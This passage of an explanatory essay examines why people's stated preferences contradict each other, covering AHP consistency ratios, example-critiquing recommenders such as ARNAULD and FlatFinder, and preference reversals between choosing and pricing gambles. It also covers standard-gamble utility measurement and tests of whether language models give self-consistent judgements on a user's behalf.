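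Rounding also causes contradictions, though mostly small ones. If three items are worth 1, 1.4 and 1.96, a person who answers in whole numbers will say that each item is worth 1 times the one before it, but that the last is worth 2 times the first. We can allow generously for rounding in Yagudin's answers. Suppose the 100 was rounded from 32, about the lowest number that would round to 100 if Yagudin was thinking in powers of ten, and each 2 was rounded from 1.5. The chain then gives 1.5 × 32 × 1.5 = 72, which is still more than twice the direct answer.

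A limit on the response scale forces some contradictions, because nobody can answer 12 on a scale from 1 to 9, even if their other answers imply it. It can't have forced any in Sempere's study, because the tool had no limit. A limit also prevents some mistakes, such as typing 10,000 on a scale that stops at 9. In a later survey of the literature, Moss notes that marketing researchers often cap how strongly people can say they prefer one brand to another, and guesses that they may want to stop people from claiming to like Coke 1,000 times as much as Pepsi.

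In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty (1999) gets around the limit by comparing things in small groups that share a member. One group runs from an unripe cherry tomato to a lime, the next from the lime to a honeydew melon, and the last from the honeydew to a large watermelon. Multiplying across the groups makes the watermelon 488 times as big as the cherry tomato, though no single answer exceeds 9. But only one fruit connects each group to the next, so there is no second route from the tomato to the watermelon to check the total against.

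The remaining explanation is that participants changed what they meant by "value" from pair to pair. Some of Sempere's participants said they were unsure what the word referred to. It could mean all the good that followed from a document, only the good that would not have happened without it, or the document's share of the credit among everyone who contributed. The choice matters a great deal for Shannon's paper, because other people might have worked out information theory soon afterwards. Someone who uses one meaning for M and J and another for L and K can give the larger gap the smaller number without making a mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that participants reported being confused. To test it, a study would need to give some participants a fixed definition and check whether their contradictions shrink. Sempere plans to specify the meaning in any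 repeat of the study, which seems sensible whether or not shifting meanings explain these two contradictions.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) in 1977. Unlike merge sort, it asks about every pair and uses the redundant answers to measure inconsistency. Someone choosing a house first compares criteria such as price and size in pairs, then compares the houses on each criterion. The method turns each set of comparisons into weights and combines them into a score for each house.

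People answer on a scale from 1 to 9. *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty and Tran, 2007) defines 3 as "moderately more dominant", 5 as "strongly", 7 as "very strongly" and 9 as "extremely", with even numbers for compromises. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if A scores 3 against B, B scores 1/3 against A. Saaty defends the nine levels partly by arguing that people can sort their responses into high, medium and low, and then divide each group into three.

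Suppose a person says that A is 2 times as good as B, B is 4 times as good as C, and A is 3 times as good as C. The answers form a 3 by 3 matrix, in which each row shows how one option compares with the others:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| **C** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

The consistent answer for A and C would have been 2 × 4 = 8. AHP measures the discrepancy in three steps:

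1. Find the matrix's principal eigenvalue, written λ. Multiplying the matrix by the right set of weights gives back the same weights, each λ times as large. With *n* options, λ equals *n* if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. For three options there is a shortcut. Divide the product of the two steps by the direct answer, which gives 8/3, and take the cube root, 1.387. Then add its reciprocal, 0.721, and 1. Here λ is 3.108.
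2. Calculate the consistency index, (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1). This is 0.108/2 = 0.054.
3. Divide by the random index, which is the average consistency index of matrices filled in at random. For three options, the table that Obata and Shiraishi print gives 0.58, so the consistency ratio is 0.054/0.58 = 0.093.

Saaty's rule accepts a ratio of up to 0.1, so these answers pass. If they had failed, the person would have had to reconsider some of them.

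### What the 0.1 rule misses

With three options, the rule allows a direct answer to be up to about 2.8 times larger or smaller than the other two answers imply, so some cycles pass. For example, if a person may use decimals and says that A is 1.3 times as good as B, B is 1.3 times as good as C, and C is 1.3 times as good as A, the consistency ratio is 0.06. Random answers also pass often. The scale from 1 to 9 and its reciprocals allow 4,913 sets of answers about three options, and 22% of them score below 0.1.

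Saaty and Tran argue that inconsistency should be about a tenth the size of the judgements. They say this is small enough not to overwhelm the judgements, while a limit of 1% would leave no room for the inconsistency that comes with learning something new. This gives a reason for a limit near 0.1, but not for choosing 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.15. Obata and Shiraishi say the original threshold had no theoretical basis. Saaty first applied it to the consistency index and later moved the same number to the consistency ratio.

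The choice of random index can also decide whether a person's answers pass. Saaty and Tran averaged 50,000 random matrices and got an index of 0.52 for three options instead of 0.58. With 0.52, the same answers in the worked example have a ratio of 0.104 and fail.

The same cut-off is stricter for some numbers of options than for others, which is why Wedley calls it "in itself, an inconsistent rule". *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports a stricter limit of 0.05 for three or four options and 0.10 for more. The paper also objects to the comparison with random matrices, because people making real judgements don't answer at random and can easily be much more consistent than random answers. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) keeps random answers as the benchmark, but uses a different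 inconsistency measure and proposes adjusting the limit to the number of experts, so that random answers from even one of them would be unlikely to pass.

A designer who asks about only some pairs, as merge sort does, needs to adjust the usual limit. One common approach fills in the missing ratios with whatever values make the whole set most consistent. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) explains that more sets then pass under the standard random index than Saaty intended, and that the problem grows with the number of missing answers.

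There is a more basic objection, which no change to the threshold would fix. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, argue that the final weights should at least preserve the order of the stated sizes. If a person gives a higher number to A over B than to C over D, the weights should show a larger ratio for A and B. They describe a set of judgements about five options for which this is impossible. Calling four of those options P, Q, R and S, the answers include:

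- P beats R by more (5) than Q beats S (3), so P/R should be greater than Q/S.
- R beats S by more (3) than P beats Q (2), so R/S should be greater than P/Q.

Multiplying the left sides gives P/S, and so does multiplying the right sides, but P/S can't be greater than itself. Yet the consistency ratio of the full set is just 0.03, lower than the 0.05 to 0.08 of three other sets for which suitable weights do exist.

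Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that this condition considers only direct answers, while AHP's weights also reflect indirect comparisons, such as what comparing P with Q and Q with S implies about P and S. They argue that forcing the weights to follow the direct answers could make the weights less accurate. This is a reasonable defence of the weights, but it doesn't show that the consistency ratio can detect the kind of conflict Bana e Costa and Vansnick describe.

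Saaty and Tran warn that consistent answers may be wrong. In their example, four items have true values of 12, 6, 1.33 and 1. The largest is 12 times the smallest, but the scale stops at 9. A perfectly consistent set of answers within the scale gives the last two items equal weights of 0.065, while an inconsistent set recovers their true weights of 0.066 and 0.049. The example shows that inconsistent answers can be more accurate, but Saaty and Tran chose the numbers to make this point, so it doesn't show that they usually are.

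Their tests with known answers suggest that very high inconsistency is still a warning sign. About 30 people jointly compared how much Americans consume of seven drinks. Their ratio was 0.022, and most of the resulting shares were within about a percentage point of the official figures. In another test, a set of poor judgements about the areas of five shapes had an inconsistency of 0.631, and the resulting weights ranked the rectangle above the diamond, although the diamond was larger. Two examples can't establish a threshold, though, and people's preferences can rarely be checked against known answers.

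Hurley and Finan argue that greater consistency helps even when answers already pass. They simulated a decision-maker whose answers were noisy but unbiased, and found that mechanically adjusting the answers to lower the consistency ratio made the results more reliable. This finding depends heavily on the assumption that the answers are unbiased. The person who always reports square roots already has a consistency ratio of zero, so the adjustment would leave all of their wrong answers unchanged.

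Moss advises people against trying to make their ratios multiply consistently, since working out each new ratio from earlier ones makes the results depend on the order of the questions. It also defeats the purpose of redundant questions. If a person answers 2 and 10 and then calculates 20, the third answer adds no information about what they value.

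## Contradictions when users correct examples instead of answering questions

In example critiquing, the user decides what to comment on, so the program can't prevent contradictions the way merge sort does, by choosing which questions to ask. Someone looking at a list of apartments can revisit a trade-off between rent and distance that their earlier comments settled, and judge it differently.

### How a search can go in circles

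Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, give the example of a student looking for housing. She wants a low rent, an unfurnished home and a journey of less than 10 minutes to the university, but at first she mentions only the rent. Four of the seven homes on offer matter here:

| Home | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
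|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| C | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| D | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The simplest critiquing programs keep no record of earlier critiques. They look for the home most similar to the current one that satisfies the latest critique:

1. The program shows A, the cheapest home. The student objects that it is furnished.
2. The program shows B. She objects that it is too far away.
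3. The program shows D. She objects that it is too expensive.
4. The program shows B again, and the search repeats from there.

She never sees C, the home she would like best. Her critiques also look contradictory if we read each one as a preference for the next home over the one she criticised, because she then seems to prefer D to B and later B to D. Her wishes never changed. She wanted a home closer than B, but that doesn't mean she wanted D.

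A program that stores her critiques finds C as soon as she has asked for an unfurnished home and a short journey. But it also needs a way to handle critiques that conflict, and that depends on what she meant by each one.

### What a correction applies to

Gajos and Weld's ARNAULD learns users' preferences from critiques and comparisons, and supplies the weights for SUPPLE, a program that generates screen layouts. A user can critique a layout by right-clicking on a control and choosing a replacement, which ARNAULD records as a preference for the new control over the old one. When critiques don't provide enough information, ARNAULD selects pairs for the user to compare.

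The critiques are harder to interpret than the answers. In the earlier classroom example, sliders for the lights forced the controls onto several tabs. Suppose a user replaces the sliders with drop-down lists, and the tabs disappear. She may dislike sliders, in which case she would probably want lists on other screens too. Or she may like sliders but dislike tabs more.

The second motive can lead to a contradiction. Suppose this user's costs are 2 for sliders, 3 for lists and 4 for tabs. The original layout has a cost of 2 + 4 = 6 and the new one has a cost of 3, so the change makes sense. But ARNAULD records that lists are better than sliders, which is false for her. If it later shows her the two controls on their own, she will pick the slider, and the two records will conflict even though she has been consistent.

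Gajos and Weld note that the user could instead have told SUPPLE not to use tabs, which would have made her reason clear. In ARNAULD, they assume that the vast majority of critiques express preferences that hold in any situation, but they don't test this. Users may not volunteer their reasons. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to conversational agents, found that users' comments often lacked detail and rarely went beyond local corrections. One participant said it was hard to explain why a response is wrong.

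ARNAULD addresses this by also asking its follow-up question about the whole layout after critiques. This works well for a user who asks for sliders and gets tabs as a result. She can say that the slider is better but the layout as a whole is worse, and both answers are consistent with her preferences.

The follow-up is less useful when the change removes the tabs. A user who dislikes sliders and a user who dislikes only the tabs will both say that the new layout is better. ARNAULD can tell them apart with its other kind of question, which compares two options that differ in one respect. If it shows a slider and a list without the rest of the layout, the first user will pick the list and the second will pick the slider. It therefore seems safer to record the judgement about the whole layout immediately, but a general preference for lists only after asking about the controls on their own.

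Robots that learn from physical corrections face the same problem. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that one correction changes many features of a robot's movement. It cites work by Bajcsy and colleagues in which updating only the feature that changed most reduced unintended learning. The paper's own method lets the user move an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so the correction can only be attributed to the object.

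A designer also has to decide how many alternatives a critique rules out. Suppose someone replaces a list with a slider, and later replaces the slider with a box for typing a number. If the program treats each choice as the best possible control, the first critique ranks the slider above the box and the second ranks the box above the slider. ARNAULD records only that each new control is better than the one it replaced, so it consistently ranks the box first, the slider second and the list third. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) likewise treats a correction to a robot as better than what came before, but not necessarily as the best possible movement. This narrower interpretation gets less information from each critique, but it avoids contradictions that the user never expressed.

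### The ARNAULD pilot study

Gajos and Weld observed four people using ARNAULD. Two were experienced contributors to SUPPLE, and two were programmers who barely knew it. The contributors first set all the weights by hand, which took 20 to 40 minutes. With ARNAULD, each of the four produced a good set of weights in 10 to 15 minutes.

The two contributors' answers in ARNAULD disagreed with their own hand-set weights 26% and 22% of the time. In a further 12% and 9% of cases, either the answer or the weights showed a preference between the options, but not both. Gajos and Weld conclude that setting weights by hand is difficult, which is probably right, since SUPPLE has more than 40 of them. But the study can't show which of two conflicting judgements was mistaken, or whether seeing real layouts changed the contributors' minds. Both contributors also set the weights first, so practice may have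 helped them when they used ARNAULD.

Fewer than 10% of the answers to ARNAULD's own questions were ambivalent, which suggests that people usually found the options easy to tell apart, though some participants had trouble spotting every difference between complex layouts. A low rate of ambivalence doesn't show that the answers were reliable, because someone can choose firmly and still give a different answer later.

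One participant asked for an undo button that would reverse a critique or answer and remove it from what ARNAULD had learned. This seems worth building even if only one person wanted it, because people may change a control just to see what happens, and without the button that experiment stays recorded as a preference.

A study of four users can reveal a missing feature but is too small to establish how common a problem is. All four found ARNAULD easier than setting weights by hand, but if only half of similar users felt that way, all four would still say so one time in 16. The disagreement rates come from two people who both knew SUPPLE well. Nobody used a version without the follow-up questions, so the study doesn't show whether those questions reduced contradictions.

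### Preferences that people discover during a search

The main argument for critiquing is that people's first statements of their preferences are often wrong or incomplete. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) reports that every user in earlier studies changed at least one initial preference while looking for a product. Some preferences, such as a traveller's dislike of a particular airport, emerge only when a result violates them. On this view, a later critique that conflicts with an earlier statement may be a correction.

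Questions can also push people into stating the wrong preference. Faltings and colleagues describe a traveller who needs to arrive by 15:00. When asked for a departure time, the traveller assumes the trip takes five hours and says 10:00. A new direct flight leaves at 12:30 and arrives at 14:30, but a program that relies on the stated departure time won't find it. A traveller who sees the flight may well choose it, contradicting the earlier answer even though the real preference, to arrive by 15:00, hasn't changed.

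User studies suggest that critiquing helps people find what they want. In *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) compared critiquing with forms that ask for all preferences at the start. Critiquing took slightly more effort but achieved almost three times the decision accuracy, which is the share of people who still prefer the option they chose with a tool after looking through all the options.

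The same researchers also tested a way to bring out hidden preferences. Their student-housing website, FlatFinder, showed some users only the homes that best matched their stated preferences. Other users also saw suggestions, which were homes that could become the best match if the user had one more preference. For a student who has asked only for low rent, home C is a good suggestion because it would appeal to her if she also cared about distance or furniture. Among 63 online users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during the search, compared with 0.64 for the others.

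In a supervised study, 40 students used two versions, one with suggestions and one without, and then reviewed all 100 homes. Among those who started without suggestions, accuracy rose from 45% to 80% after they used the version with suggestions. Among those who started with suggestions, it fell slightly from 72% to 67% with the other version. A second search alone therefore can't explain the increase in the first group. Among students who missed their favourite the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second attempt found it, compared with 45% of the rest.

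These results support showing people examples, but neither FlatFinder study counted contradictions, so they don't establish how often a later critique corrects an earlier mistake. The students also identified their favourite home after using both versions, so the tools may have helped shape the preferences the researchers judged them against.

Letting users write their own critiques seems useful too. Pu and Chen describe a study in which 36 people compared this approach with choosing from critiques the program proposed. When people wrote their own critiques, they made more accurate choices with less mental effort and were more confident in those choices. In another study, with 28 people, accuracy rose by up to 57% when a tool prompted them to compare their choice with alternatives that were better in some ways and worse in others. Limiting people to a fixed set of critiques might prevent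 some contradictions, but it would probably make their choices worse.

Recent work on conversational recommendation suggests combining the two approaches. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants chose between replies from a recommender. They mostly favoured questions about attributes early in a conversation and requests for reactions to specific items later, once their preferences were clearer. This shows which questions people like, but they may not be the ones people answer accurately. The example of the traveller's departure time shows a risk of asking about attributes first.

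Viappiani and colleagues recommend critiquing mainly for people who don't know the available options and for purchases of low or medium cost. They expect other methods to work better for very important decisions by people who understand their preferences well.

### When to replace the older statement

When critiques conflict, some programs always keep the newest one. Contreras and Salamó describe such a system in *Data-driven decision making in Critique-based Recommenders*. If a user asks for a camera under $300 and later asks for one over $400, the program deletes the first request. If the user instead asks for one under $200, the program replaces the old limit with the lower one. Contreras and Salamó justify this by arguing that users learn about the products as they search.

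The rule makes sense for the lower limit, because a camera under $200 also satisfies the earlier request. It is riskier in the first case. Few people want a higher price for its own sake, so the user may be using price as a sign of quality. Deleting the $300 limit and searching only above $400 will exclude any good camera at $280.

Faltings and colleagues' approach keeps the old preference and adds the new one. In their example, a person who works in the city centre gives apartments there 200 points, those in the suburb of Morges 100 and those in the suburb of Renens 0. The person then learns that Morges has the best school and adds 200 points for it. Morges now has 300 points and moves ahead of the centre, which keeps its 200-point lead over Renens. That lead is right if the person still works in the centre. If the job has moved to Renens, the old points should be removed, but the program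 can't detect the move from the new request for Morges.

A new request may also be an exception. *PairPref* (2026), a test for AI assistants, uses situations where the assistant should set aside a lasting preference that is still valid. For example, someone who prefers window seats might want an aisle seat after a knee operation. If the assistant replaced the preference, that person would still get aisle seats after the knee had healed.

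Evidence on how often people's lasting preferences change is mixed. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people the instructions for an ideal AI model that each had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But agreeing with an old answer is easier than producing it again, and broad principles may be more stable than specific preferences, such as a camera budget. *Promptile* (2026) analyses 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and finds that their preferences depended heavily on context and evolved during conversations. These findings are compatible if people keep their general preferences but apply them differently from case to case. If so, a single conflicting request is weak evidence of a lasting change.

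An explicit statement that a preference has changed is better evidence than an implied one, and it helps language models, which often miss implied changes. On one set of questions in *HorizonBench* (2026), stating the change explicitly raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 48% in one condition and from 58% to 68% in another.

The program should replace the older statement when the user says it no longer holds, or when the new one only makes it more precise. During a single search, it can also apply the newer critique without asking, since the user will see the effect in the next results and can object. It should ask when the answer will affect later searches and the newer statement could be an exception or the user could have had another motive for it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly uses questions before acting to resolve ambiguity and corrections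 afterwards to detect changed preferences. Its analysis assumes that a well-chosen yes-or-no question at least halves the probability of a wrong action. Two such questions would reduce a 40% chance of error to 10% or less, so a third could reduce it by at most another 10 percentage points, which may not justify the interruption.

Even when a newer statement replaces an older one, the program should keep the older one so that the user can restore it. *The Ins and Outs of Critiquing* describes a similar problem with programs that never show a product again after the user has criticised it. A user may reject a product as too expensive, look at cheaper ones, dislike them all and want to return to the first, but the program has already removed it.

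## Contradictions between choices, prices and ratings of the same things

A program can prevent every contradiction within one question format and still get a different ranking from another. Suppose a person ranks three gambles with merge sort and then names a price for each. Neither the comparisons nor the prices can form a cycle, because merge sort prevents cycles and numbers always have an order. But the two rankings may differ, as they did for the people who chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put the higher price on the computer.

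### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Researchers have studied this disagreement most closely with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff, such as:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

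Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the safer bet should also price it higher, but many people priced the long shot higher. This pattern, known as preference reversal, was much more common than its opposite:

| Experiment | People | Price they named | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot |
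|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price, real money | 56% | 11% |

The type of price probably explains some of the drop in the second experiment, because people ask for more when selling than they offer when buying. Selling prices for the long shots were $3.56 above their average payoff in the first experiment, while buying prices in the second were 4 cents below it. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used different bets. Buying prices are also a weaker test of consistency, because paying for a bet leaves a person with less money however it turns out, and this can produce a reversal under some consistent utility functions.

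In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. Participants answered every question three times, heard their first two answers before giving the third, and then played the bets for money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to set an offer for each bet. Participants sold the bet for the offered amount if it was at least their price, and otherwise played the bet. This rule gave them no reason to misstate their prices, because a price that was too high could make them miss offers they would have liked to accept, and one that was too low could make them sell a bet for less than it was worth to them.

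Random mistakes can't explain the results. If a share *p* of the answers come from people who truly prefer the safer bet, and people sometimes make mistakes when choosing and when pricing, then the proportions of the four possible combinations of answers determine *p*(1 − *p*). The three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, but *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, its maximum, reached when *p* is a half. Even if *p* were a half, mistakes would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was far more common than the other. People also weren't indifferent between the bets. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at 3.1 out of 4 on average, whether or not they later reversed it.

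Economists were sceptical at first. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected reversals to fade with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted. Collins and James (2015) also describe reversals as robust to these changes, though they add that Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996. The effect isn't limited to students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, both with bets that lost money on average and with bets that made money.

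### Whether circular choices are to blame

A reversal has two possible explanations. The person's choices may be circular, in which case the prices can be accurate. Or the choices may be transitive, but the person values the bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them, which violates procedure invariance.

A certain payment between the two prices can separate these explanations. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7. The researcher then offers $5 as an alternative to each bet:

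- If the person takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, the choices agree with both prices but form a cycle.
- If the person takes $5 over the long shot, the price of $7 was too high by the standard of their own choices.
- If the person takes the safer bet over $5, the price of $4 was too low by the same standard.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that preference reversals occur mainly because procedure invariance fails, and especially because people overprice long shots. Circular choices accounted for only about 5–10% of the effect.

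Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, see two weaknesses in this evidence. Participants' earnings depended only on which bet they priced higher, so they had little reason to get the amounts right. Also, a person's choices may be circular only for a narrow range of guaranteed payments, which an experiment with a few preset payments can easily miss.

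Their own experiment covered a wider range. The long shot gave a 25% chance of £50, the safer bet gave an 80% chance of £12, and both paid nothing otherwise. The 184 participants each chose between each bet and certain payments from £4 to £11, four times for every amount. They also chose between the two bets eight times. Someone who always took the bet over £7 or less, and always took the money when it was £8 or more, valued the bet at about £7.50. Participants also stated the value of each bet four times, using a slider that always started at zero. The instructions avoided mentioning prices, buying or selling.

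The two kinds of valuation gave very different results:

| | Inferred from choices | Stated with the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People with the usual reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

Eighty-five people stated a value above £12 for the long shot, which is more than the safer bet could pay, but still chose the safer bet all eight times. Circular choices therefore explain few of the reversals, although they probably explain some, given the 12 to 1 split. In another disagreement with Tversky and colleagues, Loomes and Pogrebna found that people slightly overvalued the safer bet rather than undervaluing it.

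More careful comparisons wouldn't have fixed this, because the choices were already mostly transitive. The stated values were also consistent with each other. People who gave a high value to one long shot usually did so for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between a person's stated value for a long shot and the value implied by their own choices was only 0.17. The 0.92 may partly reflect slider habits, such as always dragging it far to the right. Even so, a program that collected only slider answers would not detect the contradiction.

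If a program needs money values to predict what people will choose, it seems better to infer them from choices. This takes many questions, since the experiment used 32 choices for each bet, but a program could ask fewer by concentrating on amounts near the point where the person switches. At the least, it can ask people to choose between a few pairs of items they have already priced.

### Why the formats disagree

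Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute counts for more when it shares the units of the answer. A price is in dollars, so people give more weight to a bet's payoffs when pricing it than when choosing between bets. The same explanation covers a reversal they found between choices and prices for delayed payments, where people weigh money against time.

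Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that, when pricing a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for everything else, but not by enough. The prize needs little adjustment for the safer bet, which the person will almost certainly win, but a lot for the long shot. One participant defended a price by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter replied that the chance of winning was much less than half, the participant admitted not having thought about the odds.

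The second experiment supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher, with a correlation of 0.55, but the prize's relative size had almost no relationship with their choices. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger loss and only 34% of the time when it had the smaller one, but losses made no such difference to prices. Shared units alone can't explain this pattern, because the losses were in dollars too, but a process that starts from the prize can.

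Another possibility is that people are unsure what a bet is worth, and the long shot leaves more room for high answers. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, a person could value the long shot at up to £50 without obviously making a mistake, but the safer bet at only up to £12. They credit this idea to MacCrimmon and Smith, who predicted that the pattern might reverse if people answered with a probability instead of a price. Butler and Loomes later found some evidence for this. If this explanation is right, switching from prices to probabilities would replace one bias with another.

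These accounts deal mostly with money and risk, but choices also disagree with other formats when no gamble is involved. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, asked people about options with two attributes, such as price and quality. People were more likely to favour the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between the options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they stated a value in money or adjusted one option to match the other. Ratings fell in between. The earlier road-safety example fits this pattern if most people consider lives more important than cost, since far more people favoured the programme that saved more lives when they chose directly. The result suggests to designers that people's answers will match their choices better if they are asked how strongly they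 prefer A to B than if they are asked how much money each is worth.

Some attributes are also hard to judge without a comparison. Someone looking at a single laptop may not know whether nine hours of battery life is good, and may judge the laptop by the scratch on its lid instead. Next to a laptop with 14 hours, the battery life is easy to judge. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants said that a long shot's worth had changed when it appeared alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". One comment is weak evidence, but the results for losses fit the same explanation, since a $2 loss is easier to weigh when the other bet has a $1 loss. If this contributes to the contradictions, a program could reduce them by showing a typical option, or the usual range of each attribute, beside the item people are pricing or rating.

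### Ratings and stated priorities

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when rating how attractive the gambles were than when naming buying prices. The experiments also varied whether most of the other gambles in the set were good or poor, which changed the spacing between people's judgements but hardly affected their order.

The results contradicted contingent weighting, a theory in which people weight the attributes differently in each format. Mellers and colleagues favour a theory in which the format changes the process people use to reach a judgement. If they are right, a program can't turn ratings into prices simply by increasing the weight on money.

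People's general statements about what matters to them may also disagree with how they rate particular items. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in an AI model's responses, then rated actual responses. People who gave a quality high priority did not favour responses that scored higher on a computer-calculated measure of that quality in the text, but they did favour responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

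So the apparent contradiction came at least partly from the measurements. A program that checks ratings against stated priorities has to measure each attribute as the user understands it. Someone who wants to live "close to work" may mean a short journey time, and their ratings will seem inconsistent if the program measures kilometres.

More concrete statements were better evidence. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. But even the best use of personal information improved predictions of people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what participants in general preferred. Chen and colleagues had a median of only six conversations per person, too few to estimate individual weights well, so longer records might be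 more useful.

### Changing the outcomes of the standard gamble

Answers can conflict even when the question format stays the same and only the reference points change. In the standard gamble, researchers can replace death with another health state of known value, and the answers to the two versions should still agree.

For example, suppose a person's answers to gambles between full health and death imply a value of 0.80 for health state X and 0.65 for a worse state, Y. The person then compares X with a gamble between full health and Y. To be consistent, they should be indifferent when the chance of full health is about 43%, because 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.65 ≈ 0.80. If they are indifferent at 10% instead, the implied value of X is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

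In *The measurement of patients' values in medicine*, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982) tested the standard gamble with 64 patients, first using perfect health and death as the gamble's outcomes and then using other health states. The change significantly affected the values, and they concluded that the method is internally inconsistent. This matters because other methods were often judged against the standard gamble.

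One reply is that people's values may be stable while their treatment of probabilities is distorted. Suppose X is really worth 0.6 to the person in the example and Y is worth 0.5. This person treats a 10% chance as if it were 20%, a 65% chance as if it were 50%, and an 80% chance as if it were 60%, and gives the remaining weight to the worse outcome. Their answers are then:

1. For X against full health or death, they need a chance that feels like 60%, so they say 80%.
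2. For Y against full health or death, they need one that feels like 50%, so they say 65%.
3. For X against full health or Y, they need one that feels like 20%, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. They say 10%.

These are exactly the conflicting answers above. Taking the stated chances at face value puts the value of X at 0.80 or 0.69, depending on the gamble, and both are too high.

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) avoid the problem by using the tradeoff method, which compares two gambles with the same probabilities. In the first question, one gamble might give an even chance of €100 or €20, and the other an even chance of €0 or an amount the person names to make the two gambles equally attractive. Suppose the person names €130. The second question replaces the €100 with €130, and the person names €165.

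Let *w* be the weight that the person gives to the chance of the larger prize, *v* the weight they give to the other outcome, and *u* the utility of an amount. The two answers mean that:

- *w* × [*u*(130) − *u*(100)] = *v* × [*u*(20) − *u*(0)]
- *w* × [*u*(165) − *u*(130)] = *v* × [*u*(20) − *u*(0)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal, and *w* cancels. Going from €100 to €130 is therefore worth as much to this person as going from €130 to €165, however they distort the probabilities. The method also works with an event of unknown probability, such as the success of an operation, as long as the person treats it the same way in every question.

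In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, people were more averse to risk when the gambles involved years of life than when they involved money. The tradeoff method, however, gave utility functions with a similar curvature for both. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how people treat risk, rather than from how they value extra years or extra money. This supports correcting for distorted probabilities, but the tradeoff method usually takes a few more questions, and its gambles are harder to understand. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects every later step.

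The tradeoff method avoids one cause of inconsistency, distorted probabilities, but it can't repair answers that people have already given to other questions. Distorted probabilities can't explain preference reversals unless the distortion changes with the question format. If someone treats a 25% chance as 35% both when choosing between bets and when pricing them, their choices and prices should still agree.

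### Dollar tests for language models that stand in for a person

Some recommendation programs now put some of their questions to a language model instead of the user. They give the model a short description of what the user wants and ask it for numerical judgements. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judgements fit a single utility function.

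Ford and colleagues used two kinds of question. One asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other shows two offers with their listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. A positive answer is a price increase, which means the user prefers the second offer at the listed prices. Ford and colleagues assume that an offer's value to the user is the item's value minus its price.

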